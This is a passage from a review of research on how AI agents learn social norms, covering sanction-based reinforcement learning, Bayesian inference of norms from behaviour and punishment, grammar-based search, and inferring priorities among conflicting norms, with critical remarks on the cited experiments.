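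The classifier may have a related problem. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training it after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in the pollution environment, the group's reward rose sharply at first and then declined. They couldn't establish why, but the classifier may have forgotten what to punish because it no longer received examples of punished behavior once the agents stopped misbehaving. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but also prevents it from learning a new norm.

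### Enforced rules that protect nobody

Even a correctly attributed sanction doesn't show what the rule is for. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit others when someone obeys them, from "silly rules", which don't. Its main example comes from ethnographers' observations of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, smoke even the feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned arrow-making by working out which steps were useful would skip much of this. But the villagers mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, which suggests that the practices are norms.

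Silly rules may help a community by showing whether its members are still willing to enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents in which membership was worthwhile only if more than half the members would punish violations. The true share was 60%, but the agents were unsure of it. About three quarters of the groups where 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, keeping about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When the true share was 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. These benefits depended on enforcement placing little burden on the agents. When agents already knew how many members would punish violations, silly rules only made them worse off.

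Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a learner could make two mistakes if it treats all enforced rules alike. It might expect rules about dangerous driving to vary between places as much as dress codes do. And when it can't obey every rule, it might break an important one as readily as a silly one.

An experiment in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how difficult it can be to tell them apart. Agents collected 24 kinds of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after 100 time steps and cut the reward for each later berry from 4 points to 1. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that only others could see. When a marked agent was punished, it lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. When an unmarked agent was punished, both lost points. Other groups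 had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, with the same mark and penalty.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They ate less of it with one taboo and even less with two, apparently because the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing and at avoiding punishment. Some groups with one taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents, but those with two didn't. The second taboo increased total reward only in the middle of training, though the abstract of the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports higher overall returns without this qualification.

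The agents didn't have to work out which berries were taboo before punishing anyone, because the marks showed them who had broken a rule. They also couldn't tell from the punishments which taboo protected them. To find out, they would have had to discover the poison's delayed effect, which they had failed to do without a taboo. Köster and colleagues describe a similar case among people. Some Latin American groups add ash when they cook maize and can explain it only as tradition. But the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease that a learner would risk if it ignored every rule that seemed pointless.

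### Separating norms from habits

Language models have trouble working out what a sanction is for, even when it is immediate and consistent. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small model in a community of two others that discussed difficult exam questions. The community had a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer broke it, the others replied only "No response", and the newcomer lost the benefit of their reasoning.

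In one experiment, the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. A second model inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. The better this model was at following the norm, the more it also copied the habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the inferred rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Comparing accepted messages with refused ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

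Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, since it probably captures whatever the community requires. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and introduced habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, as children tend to do when copying has a downside. Instead, both accuracy and compliance fell for nearly all the models, and by more than half for the strongest one.

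Watching the community for longer would not necessarily help, because its members display their habits and the norm together. A newcomer can learn more by leaving out one behavior at a time and seeing whether the others still reply. Wynn and colleagues recommend designs that test whether a message would have drawn a sanction if it had lacked a given feature. In their debates, a newcomer that guesses wrong misses one exchange of ideas, so it can risk experimenting. Agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark also learned more from their own violations than from other agents'.

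## Weighing compliance, violations and sanctions by Bayesian inference

A learner can use compliance, violations and sanctions together by comparing how probable each observation would be if a certain norm were in force with how probable it would be if there were no norm. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues took this approach because one earlier method, searching the events before sanctions, works well only if people often break the norm, while another, looking for what people avoid, works well only if they nearly always obey it.

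### Candidate norms and their odds

The method considers six types of norm, all about movement on a map:

| Type | Meaning | Example for the traveler |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | visit n at some point | reach d |
| never(n) | don't visit n | never enter b |
| next(m, n) | after m, go to n next | after a, go to c next |
| not next(m, n) | after m, don't go to n next | after a, don't go to b next |
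| eventually(m, n) | after m, visit n at some later point | after c, reach d |
| never(m, n) | after m, don't visit n again | after c, stay out of b |

The learner fills in the blanks with the places on the map to get a list of candidate norms. It then keeps the odds of each candidate against the no-norm hypothesis. Odds of 3 mean that the candidate is three times as probable as there being no norm. After each observation D, the learner updates them by Bayes' rule:

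new odds = old odds × P(D | norm) / P(D | no norm)

Cranefield and colleagues use odds because probabilities would have to add up to 1 over a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Candidate norms don't form such a set, because a community can have several norms at once and different norms can have the same effect, as "after a, go to c next" and "after a, don't go to b next" do on the traveler's map. The odds of one candidate depend only on that candidate and the no-norm hypothesis, so the learner can ignore all the others, but it never considers how norms work in combination.

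### Evidence from the route

The learner assumes that each traveler first decides whether to follow the norm. Travelers who follow it choose at random among the routes that comply, and the rest choose at random among all routes. If q is the non-compliance rate, the probability of a route is

P(route | norm) = (1 − q) × P(route, choosing among compliant routes) + q × P(route, choosing among all routes)

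For the norm "never enter b" and a non-compliance rate q of 1%, a trip through c has a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 if the norm holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, so observing one roughly doubles the odds that the norm holds. A trip through b has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 if the norm holds, so observing one divides the odds by 100. On any map, a route that breaks the norm multiplies the odds by q, because only travelers who disregard the norm would take it. The method can therefore tolerate violations that would make Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm drop the norm for good.

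The observer has to know the non-compliance rate as well as the routes and the traveler's destination. The full formula can also give popular routes more weight, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted all routes equally in their experiments. A learner that weights all routes equally will mistake a common dislike of b for a norm, as Scobee and Sastry's learner would if it had the wrong reward function.

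### Evidence from sanctions

Modelling sanctions requires three more probabilities: that somebody notices a violation, that they then sanction it, and that any given step is punished for reasons unrelated to the norm. Cranefield and colleagues set these to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. A violation is then punished, for either reason, with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.98, while a harmless step is punished with probability 0.01.

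When a traveler enters b, a sanction multiplies the odds that "never enter b" is a norm by about 98, and the lack of one divides them by about 50. These factors assume that the community notices and sanctions almost every violation. If people notice only 30% of violations and sanction 30% of those, a sanction multiplies the odds by about 10, and the lack of one lowers them by only 9%.

A sanction for an action that the candidate norm allows is equally probable whether or not the norm exists, so it leaves the norm's odds unchanged. A spiteful shout at someone who hasn't littered therefore doesn't count against a ban on littering, although it could make Savarimuthu and colleagues' mining algorithm discard the ban. The Bayesian learner also treats every unpunished meal in the park as evidence against a ban on eating there.

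The learner multiplies the factor for the route by the factor for the sanction. For "never enter b", this gives:

| Observation | 1% non-compliance, reliable sanctions | 30% non-compliance, reliable sanctions | 30% non-compliance, unreliable sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip through c, no sanction | × 2.0 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Trip through b, sanction | × 0.98 | × 29 | × 3.0 |
| Trip through b, no sanction | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 | × 0.27 |

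The value of 0.98 may be surprising. If the observer is sure that people almost never disregard norms, seeing someone enter b is strong evidence against a prohibition, and the sanction only just cancels out that evidence.

Now suppose sanctions are unreliable and the non-compliance rate is 30%. The observer sees seven trips through c and three through b, and bystanders shout at two of the three travelers who enter b. The routes alone provide almost no evidence about whether there is a norm, multiplying the odds of one by only 1.1. The two shouts and one silence multiply the odds by another 89, for a total of about 99.

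These calculations depend heavily on the observer's estimate of how reliable sanctions are. Suppose sanctions are unreliable, and the observer sees ten violations and one sanction. If the observer's estimates are correct, the sanction evidence multiplies the odds of the norm by about 4. An observer who assumes near-perfect policing would divide the odds by about 20 trillion and become certain that a real norm doesn't exist. Cranefield and colleagues supplied these estimates to their learner and didn't test the effect of wrong ones. They also assume that sanctions follow violations immediately, so the method can't handle a speeding ticket that arrives two days later.

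### How well it worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 places with seven true norms. The learner watched up to 20 trips and then adopted the 18 candidates with the highest odds, even if some were less probable than the no-norm hypothesis. For comparison, they also ran the mining algorithms of Savarimuthu and colleagues and the violation-tolerant version of Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-recognition algorithm.

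They scored the learner's behavior instead of its formulas, since different formulas can allow the same trips. Precision is the share of the learner's own trips that comply with the true norms. Recall is the share of compliant trips that the learner is willing to make. A reckless learner has low precision, and an overcautious one has low recall. The results after 20 observations, all with sanctions, were:

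| Non-compliance rate | Bayesian: precision / recall | Mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method clearly did best. It even coped when travelers disregarded the norms completely, so that only the sanctions could reveal them.

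Its precision was lower, at 65%, so about one trip in three still broke a norm. Precision was already 63% after a single observation, while recall rose from 43% to 96% over the 20 trips. The learner mostly learned which of its rules were unnecessary and got little better at avoiding violations. Cranefield and colleagues don't report how often a traveler who didn't know the norms would comply by accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% comes from learning.

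There are other reasons for caution. Cranefield and colleagues say they repeated each experiment 50 times, but some reported averages, such as 17.95 norms, are impossible with 50 runs and possible with 20. They say the baselines failed because these methods infer many more norms and so forbid nearly everything. That fits plan recognition, which adopted 25 to 30 norms, but the mining algorithms adopted fewer than the Bayesian method's 18. The mining algorithms were also designed to check candidate norms with other agents, and the researchers don't mention including this step.

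The graph may also have made the experiment a poor test of learning from compliance. When Cranefield and Dhiman reused it in 2021, they noted that it was a tree, with 1,932 candidate norms. A tree has only one direct route between any two places, so unless travelers could double back, they had no choice of route, and a compliant trip could not have raised the odds of any norm.

The paper is also inconsistent about how sanctions affect recall. In the results section, sanctions improved precision but reduced recall when the non-compliance rate was 30%, possibly because stray punishments led the learner to avoid permitted trips. In the conclusion, however, sanctions substantially improve recall. The table offers no comparison, because every run in it included sanctions. The conclusion's claim closely resembles one in Cranefield and colleagues' 2015 summary of earlier experiments, in which the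 learner adopted ten norms instead of 18. It may be left over from that version, so the results section is probably the better guide to the 2016 experiments.

### Searching a grammar of norms

A finite list of candidate norms leaves out any that nobody thought to include. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules, each with a probability, for building expressions. Because the rules can apply repeatedly, the grammar can produce obligations with any number of nested conditions, such as "if you have just put a red block in zone 1, and before that a green square in zone 2, put the next block in zone 3".

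The grammar also supplies the prior probabilities. It gives the no-norm hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It favors short conditions over long ones, and general terms such as "any color" over specific ones. A superfluous permission makes an expression longer and so less probable, so the learner prefers the version without it.

The learner can't examine infinitely many expressions, so it searches at random with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a complicated probability distribution:

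1. Generate a random expression from the grammar.
2. Pick a random part of it and replace that part with a newly generated one.
3. Compare the two expressions by multiplying each one's prior probability by the likelihood of the observations, with a correction for how easily the search moves between them.
4. If the new expression does better, keep it. If it does worse, keep it only some of the time, and less often the worse it is.
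5. Repeat from step 2, recording the current expression each time.

If the search runs long enough, it should visit each expression in proportion to its probability. Cranefield and Dhiman added a handicap for expressions that explain the behavior no better than the no-norm hypothesis. Without it, the search could spend much of its time on norms irrelevant to the task.

### Why tighter rules win

The likelihood favors rules that leave fewer options, provided the behavior fits them, which researchers often call the size principle. In the robot task, Cranefield and Dhiman assume that a compliant robot chooses at random among the zones it is allowed to use, so the probability of a move is 1 divided by the number of permitted zones.

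Suppose the robot puts five blocks in a row in zone 2. With no norm, each move has a probability of 1/3. If the robot is complying, a prohibition on zone 1 would raise that to 1/2, and an obligation to use zone 2 would raise it to 1. The five moves are then 7.6 times as likely under the prohibition as under no norm, and 243 times as likely under the obligation. The prohibition also fits the moves, but it doesn't explain why the robot never used zone 3.

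If the robot then puts a sixth block in zone 3, the obligation fits the sequence only if the robot broke it, and the prohibition becomes the better explanation. Adding a permission can make the obligation fit again. If the sixth block is square, the rule "use zone 2, but squares may go in zone 3" fits every move and still explains why the other blocks went to zone 2.

The same principle explains the doubled odds after a trip through c and Scobee and Sastry's formula for avoided options. People seem to reason similarly about whom a rule applies to. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults used statistical evidence when they judged the scope of an unfamiliar rule from examples of violations.

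The principle assumes random choice. If a robot always used zone 2 because it is closest, each block would make the learner more confident in an obligation that does not exist.

### A successful search with an unreliable distribution

Cranefield and Dhiman tested the method on one true norm, the obligation with an exception for square blocks described at the start of this report. They ran three trials at each of 12 non-compliance rates from 0 to 0.55. Up to a rate of about 0.25, the most probable expression that the search found was the true norm or an equivalent one. At higher rates, the no-norm hypothesis was sometimes more probable. This mistake is sensible when so much of the behavior disregards the norm, and it is safer than inferring a different rule.

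They also measured precision and recall for the expression the search visited most often. Precision ranged from 77% to 98% and recall from 88% to 98%, with no steep decline even at a rate of 0.55. But this norm is easy to obey by accident. Suppose one of the five blocks is red and none of the others is square. A robot that knows nothing about the norm breaks it only if it puts the red block in zone 1, doesn't move that block last, and then puts the next block in the wrong zone. The chance of this is 1/3 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 18%, so the robot's precision would be about 82%.

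The search did not converge. The researchers ran ten searches, or chains, from different starting points and compared them with a statistic called R-hat, which approaches 1 as chains come to agree. The average R-hat rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they included longer stretches of the chains. The number of times a chain visits an expression is therefore a poor guide to that expression's probability. The learner can still calculate the relative probability of any two expressions, so it can pick the best one it has found. However, it can't reliably estimate how much probability to assign to the alternatives, and such estimates are one of the main reasons for using a Bayesian method.

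The new method considers a larger space of possible norms than the earlier travel task needs, but this reduced its performance on that task only modestly. When the non-compliance rate was 1%, it performed about as well as the old method, with 68% precision and 90% recall. At 30%, its precision was about 7% worse than the old method's and its recall about 5% worse.

### Several agents and several norms

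*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses a setting closer to community life. A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, each with its own rewards. In the paper's game, agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The agents have territories and different roles, such as farmer and cleaner. Norms may require them to leave the last apples in an orchard, clean the river or pay the cleaner.

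The learner assumes that all other agents know the norms and take them into account when planning. For each of 68 candidate norms, it calculates how valuable each action would be to another agent if that norm were in force, and treats more valuable actions as more probable. Passing up an apple is therefore stronger evidence of a prohibition than passing up an empty patch of ground. Each candidate starts with a probability of 5%, and the learner adopts it once the probability reaches 95%. The experiments include no sanctions.

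A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 time steps, in 13 runs for each condition. When five norms were in force, it had learned 83% of them by the end. Agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, need millions of steps. But the Bayesian newcomer had an advantage, because it started with a reasonably accurate model of its world and a list of norms that included the right ones.

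The learner also adopted many norms that didn't exist. Only 32% of the norms it adopted were real, which works out at roughly four real norms and nine false ones. (These figures count formulas, so they aren't comparable with the behavioral scores above.) Precision had been 47% after a quarter of the episode, so watching for longer made it worse. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons:

- **Side effects of other norms.** The learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. In fact, the river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it.
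- **Overlapping norms.** Considering every combination of 68 norms would be impractical, so the learner updates each one as if it were the only norm in force. Evidence for "clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty" then also supports similar rules with other thresholds. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could see that one rule makes the others unnecessary.

The learner also missed a real norm, the farmers' obligation to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the obligation, so its confidence in the norm averaged only 40% after 300 steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz's distinction between what happened and what the agent was trying to do would help here.

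False norms can become real if enough agents believe in them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no norms in force. Each tried out the norms it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence, and the group converged on shared rules. Many of these rules were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. In another experiment, older agents "died" and novices replaced them. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so novices had few chances to see anyone fulfill it.

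### Norms between governments

Nearly all of these tests use simulations, where researchers know the right answer. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the method to real events in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*. GDELT is a public database that software compiles from news reports. The researchers took events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019, sorted them into 20 categories such as "consult", "threaten" and "provide aid", and linked events that appeared in the same news reports. This produced 513,906 sequences.

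The no-norm hypothesis was the main difficulty, because nobody has a list of the plans that governments choose from. The researchers instead trained a statistical model to predict each event from the ones before it. They considered 1,640 candidate norms, each requiring or forbidding a category of event, either always or after some other event. Expressions of disapproval, rejections and reductions in relations counted as sanctions. For each norm, they estimated the rates of compliance and sanctioning from the data rather than assuming them.

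They found 173 norms with better odds than the no-norm hypothesis, and 154 of these were conditional obligations. The top three were:

| Norm | Compliance | Violations sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the other government | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| If the other government consults you, consult in return | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Express an intention to cooperate | 3.2% | 0.4% |

To check the top norm, Murali and colleagues used the statistical model to generate 58 artificial datasets without norms. Adding the norm improved the fit to the real data but not to any of the artificial datasets, so the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

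It is still doubtful that these are norms. Governments ignore the supposed duty to consult more than three quarters of the time, and others almost never object, so the duty hardly meets Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. Relying on news coverage is another problem, because a consultation that no reporter wrote about counts as a violation.

The better fit may also have little to do with obligation. The norm hypothesis predicts sequences with a consultation differently from those without one, which improves the fit if the two groups differ in ways the baseline missed, whether or not anybody expects governments to consult. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether governments are aware of these rules. They argue that the presence of sanctions for every inferred norm is some reason to think the norms are real. But they don't compare the 1.1% with how often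 governments criticize each other when no norm has been broken, and their model, unlike the 2016 method, doesn't allow for stray punishments.

### Recent directions

*Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies and finds that scalability, adaptability and real-world use remain weak points. It recommends using large language models and testing in more complex environments.

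Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, those in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) infer norms from behavior that doesn't seem to benefit the agent concerned, but they then adjust their belief in each norm according to how effective it proves in practice. This could help agents choose good norms, but it is a risky way to identify existing ones. A community may strictly enforce a rule that achieves nothing, like the Awá's rules about arrows, and a newcomer who stopped believing the rule existed would get into trouble.

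*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* is about learning norms from what people say. It argues for replacing ordinary probabilities with belief functions, which can assign support to a group of hypotheses without dividing that support among them. After many trips through c, for example, a learner could strongly believe that either "never enter b" or "after a, go to c next" is in force, without having to say how probable each one is.

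Language models could remove the need for a formal grammar. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using them to propose plausible norms, or to judge whether behavior complies with a norm written in ordinary language. Wynn and colleagues use a prompt that asks a language model to make a similar inference without the mathematics. For each community member, the model describes what that member seems to believe the norm is, and rates how strongly the member is enforcing it as "none", "weak" or "strong". The model is instructed to assume that the other members know the norm, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also does. But the prompt gives no rule for how much a single refusal to reply should change the model's estimate of the norm. In a Bayesian method, the likelihoods provide that rule.

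## Inferring which norm takes priority from how conflicts are resolved

A newcomer who has learned all of a community's norms still needs to know which one to break when they conflict, as they do for the traveler when the road through c closes. The formulas alone don't show this, and in standard deontic logic, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) avoids this problem by giving each norm a priority weight, so that an agent can compare violations. An observer can then try to infer the weights from how an agent resolves its conflicts.

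### Choosing the least serious violation

Kasenberg and Scheutz resolve norm conflicts by looking for the policy with the lowest weighted violation cost. At every step, the agent decides separately for each norm whether to keep or suspend it, and each suspension adds that norm's discounted weight to the total. Maximizing the probability of obeying all norms at once wouldn't help the agent choose in a conflict, because that probability is zero under every policy.

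They tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.99 and four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waits. If someone makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes to clean it up.

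In another scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and at each step a person has a 12.5% chance of walking in and getting hurt. Leaving the glass for one step has an expected loss of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but there is an 80% chance that the person will still be on the phone when the robot arrives. Giving the warning and then leaving the glass there forever has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. That is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

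This last decision depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. Leaving a room dirty forever carries a total penalty of only 100 because later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

The method also becomes impractical as the number of norms grows. Each norm adds its own automaton to the model and doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations. Four norms give 16 combinations for every ordinary action, and 20 norms give more than a million.

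### Working backward to the weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), reverse the problem. The learner already knows the norms, observes an agent's behavior, and looks for the weights that best explain it. Kasenberg outlines how the algorithm works:

1. Interpret the observed behavior as a policy in the product of the MDP and the norms' automata.
2. For a given set of weights, find the optimal policy with the forward method.
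3. Measure how far apart the two policies are by their relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Scobee and Sastry use.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, using gradient descent and fixed-point iteration (repeating a calculation on its own output until the result stops changing).

To fit the weights, the learner has to decide which norms the agent was suspending at each step, but the most plausible answer depends on the weights. This circularity may be why the algorithm uses fixed-point iteration, which can alternate between interpreting the behavior and refitting the weights.

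The result is a set of weights under which an agent doing its best to obey the norms would behave approximately as the demonstrator did. Kasenberg gives no figures for how close these weights are to the demonstrator's real ones. There is little reason to expect a close match, because very different weights can produce the same behavior.

### How much a choice reveals

Suppose a care home has two norms. Norm A forbids interrupting a conversation, and norm B forbids blocking the corridor. A care worker with a trolley finds two residents chatting in the way. The worker could interrupt them for one time step or wait and block the corridor for three. The worker interrupts. If we ignore discounting, this shows that

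w_A < 3 w_B

The next day, the worker blocks the corridor for one step instead of interrupting for two, which shows that w_B < 2 w_A. Together, the two choices put the ratio of A's weight to B's between one half and three. (The ratio could also be exactly at either limit, if the worker was indifferent.)

A third conflict narrows the range only if its tipping point falls within that range. A choice between interrupting for two steps and blocking the corridor for three would be a useful test, because the worker should interrupt if the ratio is below 1.5 and wait if it is above. A choice between interrupting for one step and blocking the corridor for ten would add nothing, because a ratio below three already implies that the worker would interrupt.

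Discounting changes these limits. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps count for 2.71 and two count for 1.9, so the range becomes 0.53 to 2.71 if all the violations would begin at once. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will therefore get the wrong limits.

The learner can infer only the ratios between the robot's weights from its choices, because multiplying all four weights by ten would leave its behavior unchanged. The learner can therefore set one weight to 1 and express the others relative to it. It can also multiply ratios to compare two weights indirectly, but the uncertainty grows. If A's weight is between one half and three times B's, and B's is between two and four times C's, then A's is between one and 12 times C's.

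The observer can learn about the weights only from conflicts, so it has to recognize them. This can be hard because the norms may not contradict each other directly. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) detects conflicts with a principle called inheritance, under which an obligation extends to whatever it logically implies. For example, once the road through c closes, reaching d implies going through b. The obligation to reach d then extends to entering b, which directly contradicts the prohibition.

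Some people treat a norm as absolute, but an observer can't easily distinguish this from giving it a large weight. Suppose the worker never interrupts, even when waiting means blocking the corridor for 50 steps. This shows that the ratio is above 50, but not whether any number of steps would be enough to make the worker interrupt. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocking the corridor forever adds up to only 100 times B's weight, so any ratio above 100 will make the norm look absolute when both violations would start immediately. The robot's norms against damage and dirt have a ratio of 200, so no amount of dirt would justify the robot damaging itself now.

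Choices that involve risk are more informative. An agent with the robot's weights would accept a less than 1 in 400 chance of injuring someone to avoid leaving a room dirty forever. An agent that ranked injury strictly above dirt would never accept an avoidable risk of injury to keep a room clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention such a strict ranking as an alternative to weights. But the observer then needs to know how large the agent thinks the risk is, because an agent that underestimates the risk will look like one that doesn't care about the norm.

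People are also inconsistent. If the worker faces the first conflict ten times and interrupts eight times, the ratio would have to be both below and above three. One solution is to borrow Scobee and Sastry's assumption that worse options are exponentially less likely. Interrupting four times as often as waiting then means the two costs differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Under this assumption, the worker chooses the less serious violation more reliably when both weights are larger, even if their ratio stays the same. Doubling both weights would double the difference in penalty and raise the expected share of interruptions from 80% to 94%. The ratio still shows which norm matters more and by how much.

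### Ranking reasons by precedent

Courts have long inferred priorities from how earlier courts settled conflicts. The philosopher John Horty and others have formalized this practice as the reason model of precedent. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) extends the model to precedents that contradict each other.

The model describes a case by its factors, each of which favors one side. The court decides for one side and cites a reason, which is a set of one or more factors favoring that side. Under this decision, the cited reason outranks every reason for the losing side present in the case. Adding factors to the cited reason can only make it stronger, so the larger reason also outranks the losing side's reasons.

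Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, include a summary of a 2023 talk in which Canavotto suggested using the model for a robot childminder. The robot would build up its norms piece by piece from decisions about particular situations. Suppose it has seen two parents decide whether a child may watch television:

| | For television | Against television | Decision | Reason cited |
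|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | homework done, rainy day | close to bedtime | yes | homework done |
| Second parent | homework done | close to bedtime, headache | no | close to bedtime |

The first decision shows that finished homework outranks bedtime, but not whether rain alone would have been enough. If the robot hadn't heard the reason, it could have concluded only that homework and rain together outrank bedtime. Most of the learners described so far observe only behavior, so they would miss this information.

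If the first decision were the only precedent, the robot could still refuse television to a child with a headache. Its reason would have to include the headache, which the first parent didn't consider, because citing bedtime alone would contradict the precedent. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and it lets exceptions accumulate without anyone having to list them in advance.

The second parent did cite bedtime alone, so the two precedents contradict each other. The original model requires every new decision to be consistent with all earlier ones, which is impossible if the earlier ones are already inconsistent. Canavotto instead adopts Horty's suggestion that a new decision must not introduce new contradictions.

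Now suppose all four factors are present. The robot may allow television because of the homework and the rain, or refuse it because of bedtime and the headache. It cannot allow television because of the homework alone, since that would rank homework above bedtime and a headache combined, and the second parent's decision implies the opposite. For a similar reason, it cannot refuse because of bedtime alone. Canavotto proves that this rule always permits some decision, and that the precedents never require both a yes and a no.

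The model is also practical to apply. Ten factors on each side produce about a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto shows that checking a decision doesn't require examining them all. With 50 precedents for each side, 150 comparisons are enough.

Precedents rank reasons but don't measure how far apart they are. The robot would know that homework outranks bedtime, but not whether an hour past bedtime is worse than a minute past it, unless somebody defined these as separate factors. Weights can express these differences of degree. But fitting weights to the two parents' decisions would produce a compromise that might match neither parent's view, while the reason model preserves the disagreement and limits its effects.

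### How people settled conflicts over location sharing

In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's choices between conflicting norms are predictable. They studied an app that lets family members agree on when to share their locations. In one pair of scenarios, a father wants his eight-year-old daughter to share her location when she gets to the park, because she is going there alone for the first time. He also wants her not to share it between 3 and 5 p.m., when he has a meeting. If she reaches the park at 4 p.m., the app has to break one of the norms.

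The researchers recruited 396 adults online and asked each to play a parent or a child in eight scenarios. Participants wrote a request for each scenario, and whenever two of their requests conflicted, they said which they preferred. This produced 1,067 conflicts.

Participants also divided a pie chart among five values: friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. They did this once to show how important each value was in general, and again for each request to show how much the request supported each value. The researchers proposed that people would prefer the request whose chart was closer to their general one.

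They preferred the more recent request 65.5% of the time, which fits the old legal principle that a later rule overrides an earlier one. They also preferred obligations to prohibitions 62.9% of the time. The researchers then built statistical models from different combinations of these factors, all of which allowed for differences between participants:

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
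|---|---|
| Recency | 68.4% |
| Recency and values | 75.1% |
| Recency and norm type (obligation or prohibition) | 77.6% |
| Recency, norm type and values | 77.9% |

Values helped when the model wasn't given the norm type, but added only 0.3 percentage points when it was. Participants largely agreed on which values each request supported, and their average opinion was as useful as each individual's own. A system could therefore avoid asking every user to rate every norm.

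These percentages probably overstate how well the models would predict new conflicts, since Kayal and colleagues don't describe testing the models on choices that weren't used to build them. The preference for obligations may also be specific to the scenarios. There were only eight conflicting pairs, and in the father's case the obligation is about a child's safety while the prohibition is about an undisturbed meeting. The effect of recency could partly come from the layout, because the later request was always on the right of the screen. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and also that adults playing roles may not choose as real families would.

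The same person wrote both requests in every conflict, so the later one may have been a change of mind. When different people impose the norms, their authority could matter more than the order. Kayal and colleagues expect the relationship between these people to be important, but they didn't test it.

### When priorities depend on context

A learner that assigns each norm a fixed weight cannot represent the effect of recency. If people favor the later of two requests, the same request can win when it comes second and lose when it comes first. A rule about recency can represent this pattern.

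Ordinary changes of context cause the same problem. During the day, the care worker's choices put the ratio of A to B between one half and three. Suppose that at night, when residents talk quietly to calm each other, the worker blocks the corridor for five steps instead of interrupting them for one, which puts the ratio above five. A learner that combines all these choices might settle on a ratio of four, which is too high for the day and too low for the night.

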